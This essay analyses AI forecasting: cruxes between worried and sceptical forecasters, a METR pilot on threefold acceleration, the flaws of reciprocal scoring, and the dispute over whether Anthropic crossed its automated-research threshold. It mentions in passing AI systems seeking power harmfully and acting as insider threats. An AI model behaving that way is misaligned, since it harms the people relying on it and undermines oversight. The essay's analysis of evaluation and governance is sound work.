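People often argue about progress in AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, but many of these questions were weak cruxes. This seriously limits short-term tests, since most of them measure capabilities. The two groups already had similar expectations about capabilities in this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics.

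Even the strong cruxes differed between the groups. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would change one group's views might therefore not change the other's.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% and 30% for AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and a test in 2030 can contradict the worried group's timeline more easily than a timeline that spans centuries.

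A commenter on the institute's summary wrote that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. This is somewhat persuasive, but those people earned their records on questions about ordinary events. Another noted that predicting a break with precedent requires a longer argument than predicting that the usual pattern will continue.

Some recent evidence is closer to what the sceptics asked for. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That doesn't settle the METR question, which is about an evaluator's findings on dangerous capabilities.

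### What would predict a threefold acceleration?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried the same approach on a nearer outcome, a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They defined progress as growth in effective compute, which counts better software as well as more computing power. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

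They then asked how several possible findings would change that forecast. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concluded that such a finding would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

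The experts' small change is hard to interpret. An expert who moved from 20% to 20.5% might think that month-long projects reveal little about acceleration, or she might be 90% sure that AI will pass the test, in which case she should lower her forecast to 15.5% if it fails. The published medians are consistent with either view, and a group's medians need not satisfy the formula that each member's forecasts should.

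Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks take about a day. Many expected AI to saturate it by 2027. If someone gives that an 85% chance, seeing it happen can raise their 20% forecast of another event to at most 23.5%. One participant also expected developers to train for the test, even if only by accident, and another thought it didn't test novelty or open-ended planning.

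By the end of 2025 the best RE-Bench score was above human expert level but below the 1.4 in the pilot's question. The month-long test still looks some way off. In November 2026 the 50% time horizon was about a working week, and the models that Kinniment and colleagues tested still couldn't design useful evaluations. At the recent pace, the time horizon would take two doublings, or about seven months, to reach a month. But succeeding half the time on mostly checkable tasks is a much lower standard than beating human researchers on open-ended ones.

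Progress seems to have sped up before this sign appeared, so anyone waiting for AI to master month-long research before expecting acceleration would have had no warning. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while models were still failing at open-ended work. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's trend appear earlier, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

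A doubling of the pace of progress at one company is well short of the pilot's outcome, which requires an average of three times the 2018–2024 pace over two years. The last two-year period that ends before 2029 covers 2027 and 2028. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times that pace in 2028 to reach the average. METR's estimate for Anthropic also uses a later baseline, and the published evidence for it is mostly benchmark scores, which may not track effective compute closely.

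The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. They raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the experts' forecasts rose by many more percentage points than the superforecasters'. The experts generally thought such an acceleration implied AGI, whereas the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

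There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians considerably. Still, both the pilot and the adversarial collaboration suggest that agreeing about how fast AI will improve doesn't lead people to agree about what will happen next.

### Scoring without an outcome

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. For example, Tetlock and his co-authors (2026) asked five groups, from economists to the general public, how AI would affect the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, which anyone can check against actual growth. The survey also asked for forecasts that assumed "rapid" AI progress, which can't be scored if progress isn't rapid.

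People who make forecasts for 2100 won't live to see the result, so researchers can instead score each forecaster on how well she predicts other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. If she thinks the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their median forecast is to work out the right answer herself.

But the method also rewards herding. Suppose ten forecasters each think a risk is 20% but expect the others to say 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the group's median, each does best to answer 2%. All ten then get perfect scores, and the published median is a tenth of what they all believe. A published figure from an earlier survey could easily become the answer everyone expects from the others.

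People already pay attention to one another without such a reward. In the adversarial collaboration, whether their peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. Following peers can be sensible, because they may have noticed something new, but if everyone waits for everyone else, the group will react slowly to a real warning.

LEAP uses a related design when it asks what share of its panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. The vote will give the institute a number to score against even if people disagree about which scenario came true, but a forecast of the vote doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average,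 about 36%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%.

At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question in much the same way as the institute, which mistook the answers for probabilities of rapid progress. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel, because a stubborn panellist who will call any future "rapid" can still give an honest forecast of what his colleagues will say. That is true, but a single forecast combines the forecaster's view of AI with her view of the panel. Asking for her own probability of rapid progress as well would separate the two, even though nobody could score that answer objectively.

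### Who decides that a sign has appeared?

AI companies have written some warning signs into their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires both a doubling of pace that AI has plausibly caused and a trend that seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model could instead meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in November that its newest model did not seem close to that.

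The dispute is about whether the doubling has happened. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR and Anthropic may therefore have disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe evidence close to the threshold. If the chance of a crossing was 40%, both "not yet" and "plausibly crossed" were fair descriptions. Anthropic could have waited under a rule that requires action once a crossing is more likely than not, but it would have had to act in the summer under a rule that requires action unless a crossing is unlikely. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because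 a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed warning.

Anthropic's position then changed within weeks. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past. On 9 November it said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

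There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But counting expectations makes the warning sign partly a forecast. If Anthropic forms its expectation by extending the same scores that outside forecasters use, those forecasters shouldn't treat its announcement as separate evidence of acceleration.

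Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects most of the data and decides whether it has met the threshold. It also has reasons to favor either answer. Declaring the threshold met commits it to costly work, including recording critical development activity and using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems. But a company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide a risk, and rapid progress may attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

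METR offers a partial check. After reviewing the February risk report, it published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. In the autumn METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline its requests for information and that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

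News coverage can make such a judgement look firmer than it is. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on its team agreed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A public body with subpoena power could check the evidence without publishing the commercial secrets in it, but it would need people able to interpret data that METR itself found ambiguous.

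An evaluator could later check Anthropic's expectation if the company gave numbers and a date. But the November filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. If progress in 2027 falls short of a doubling, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic's forecast was wrong.
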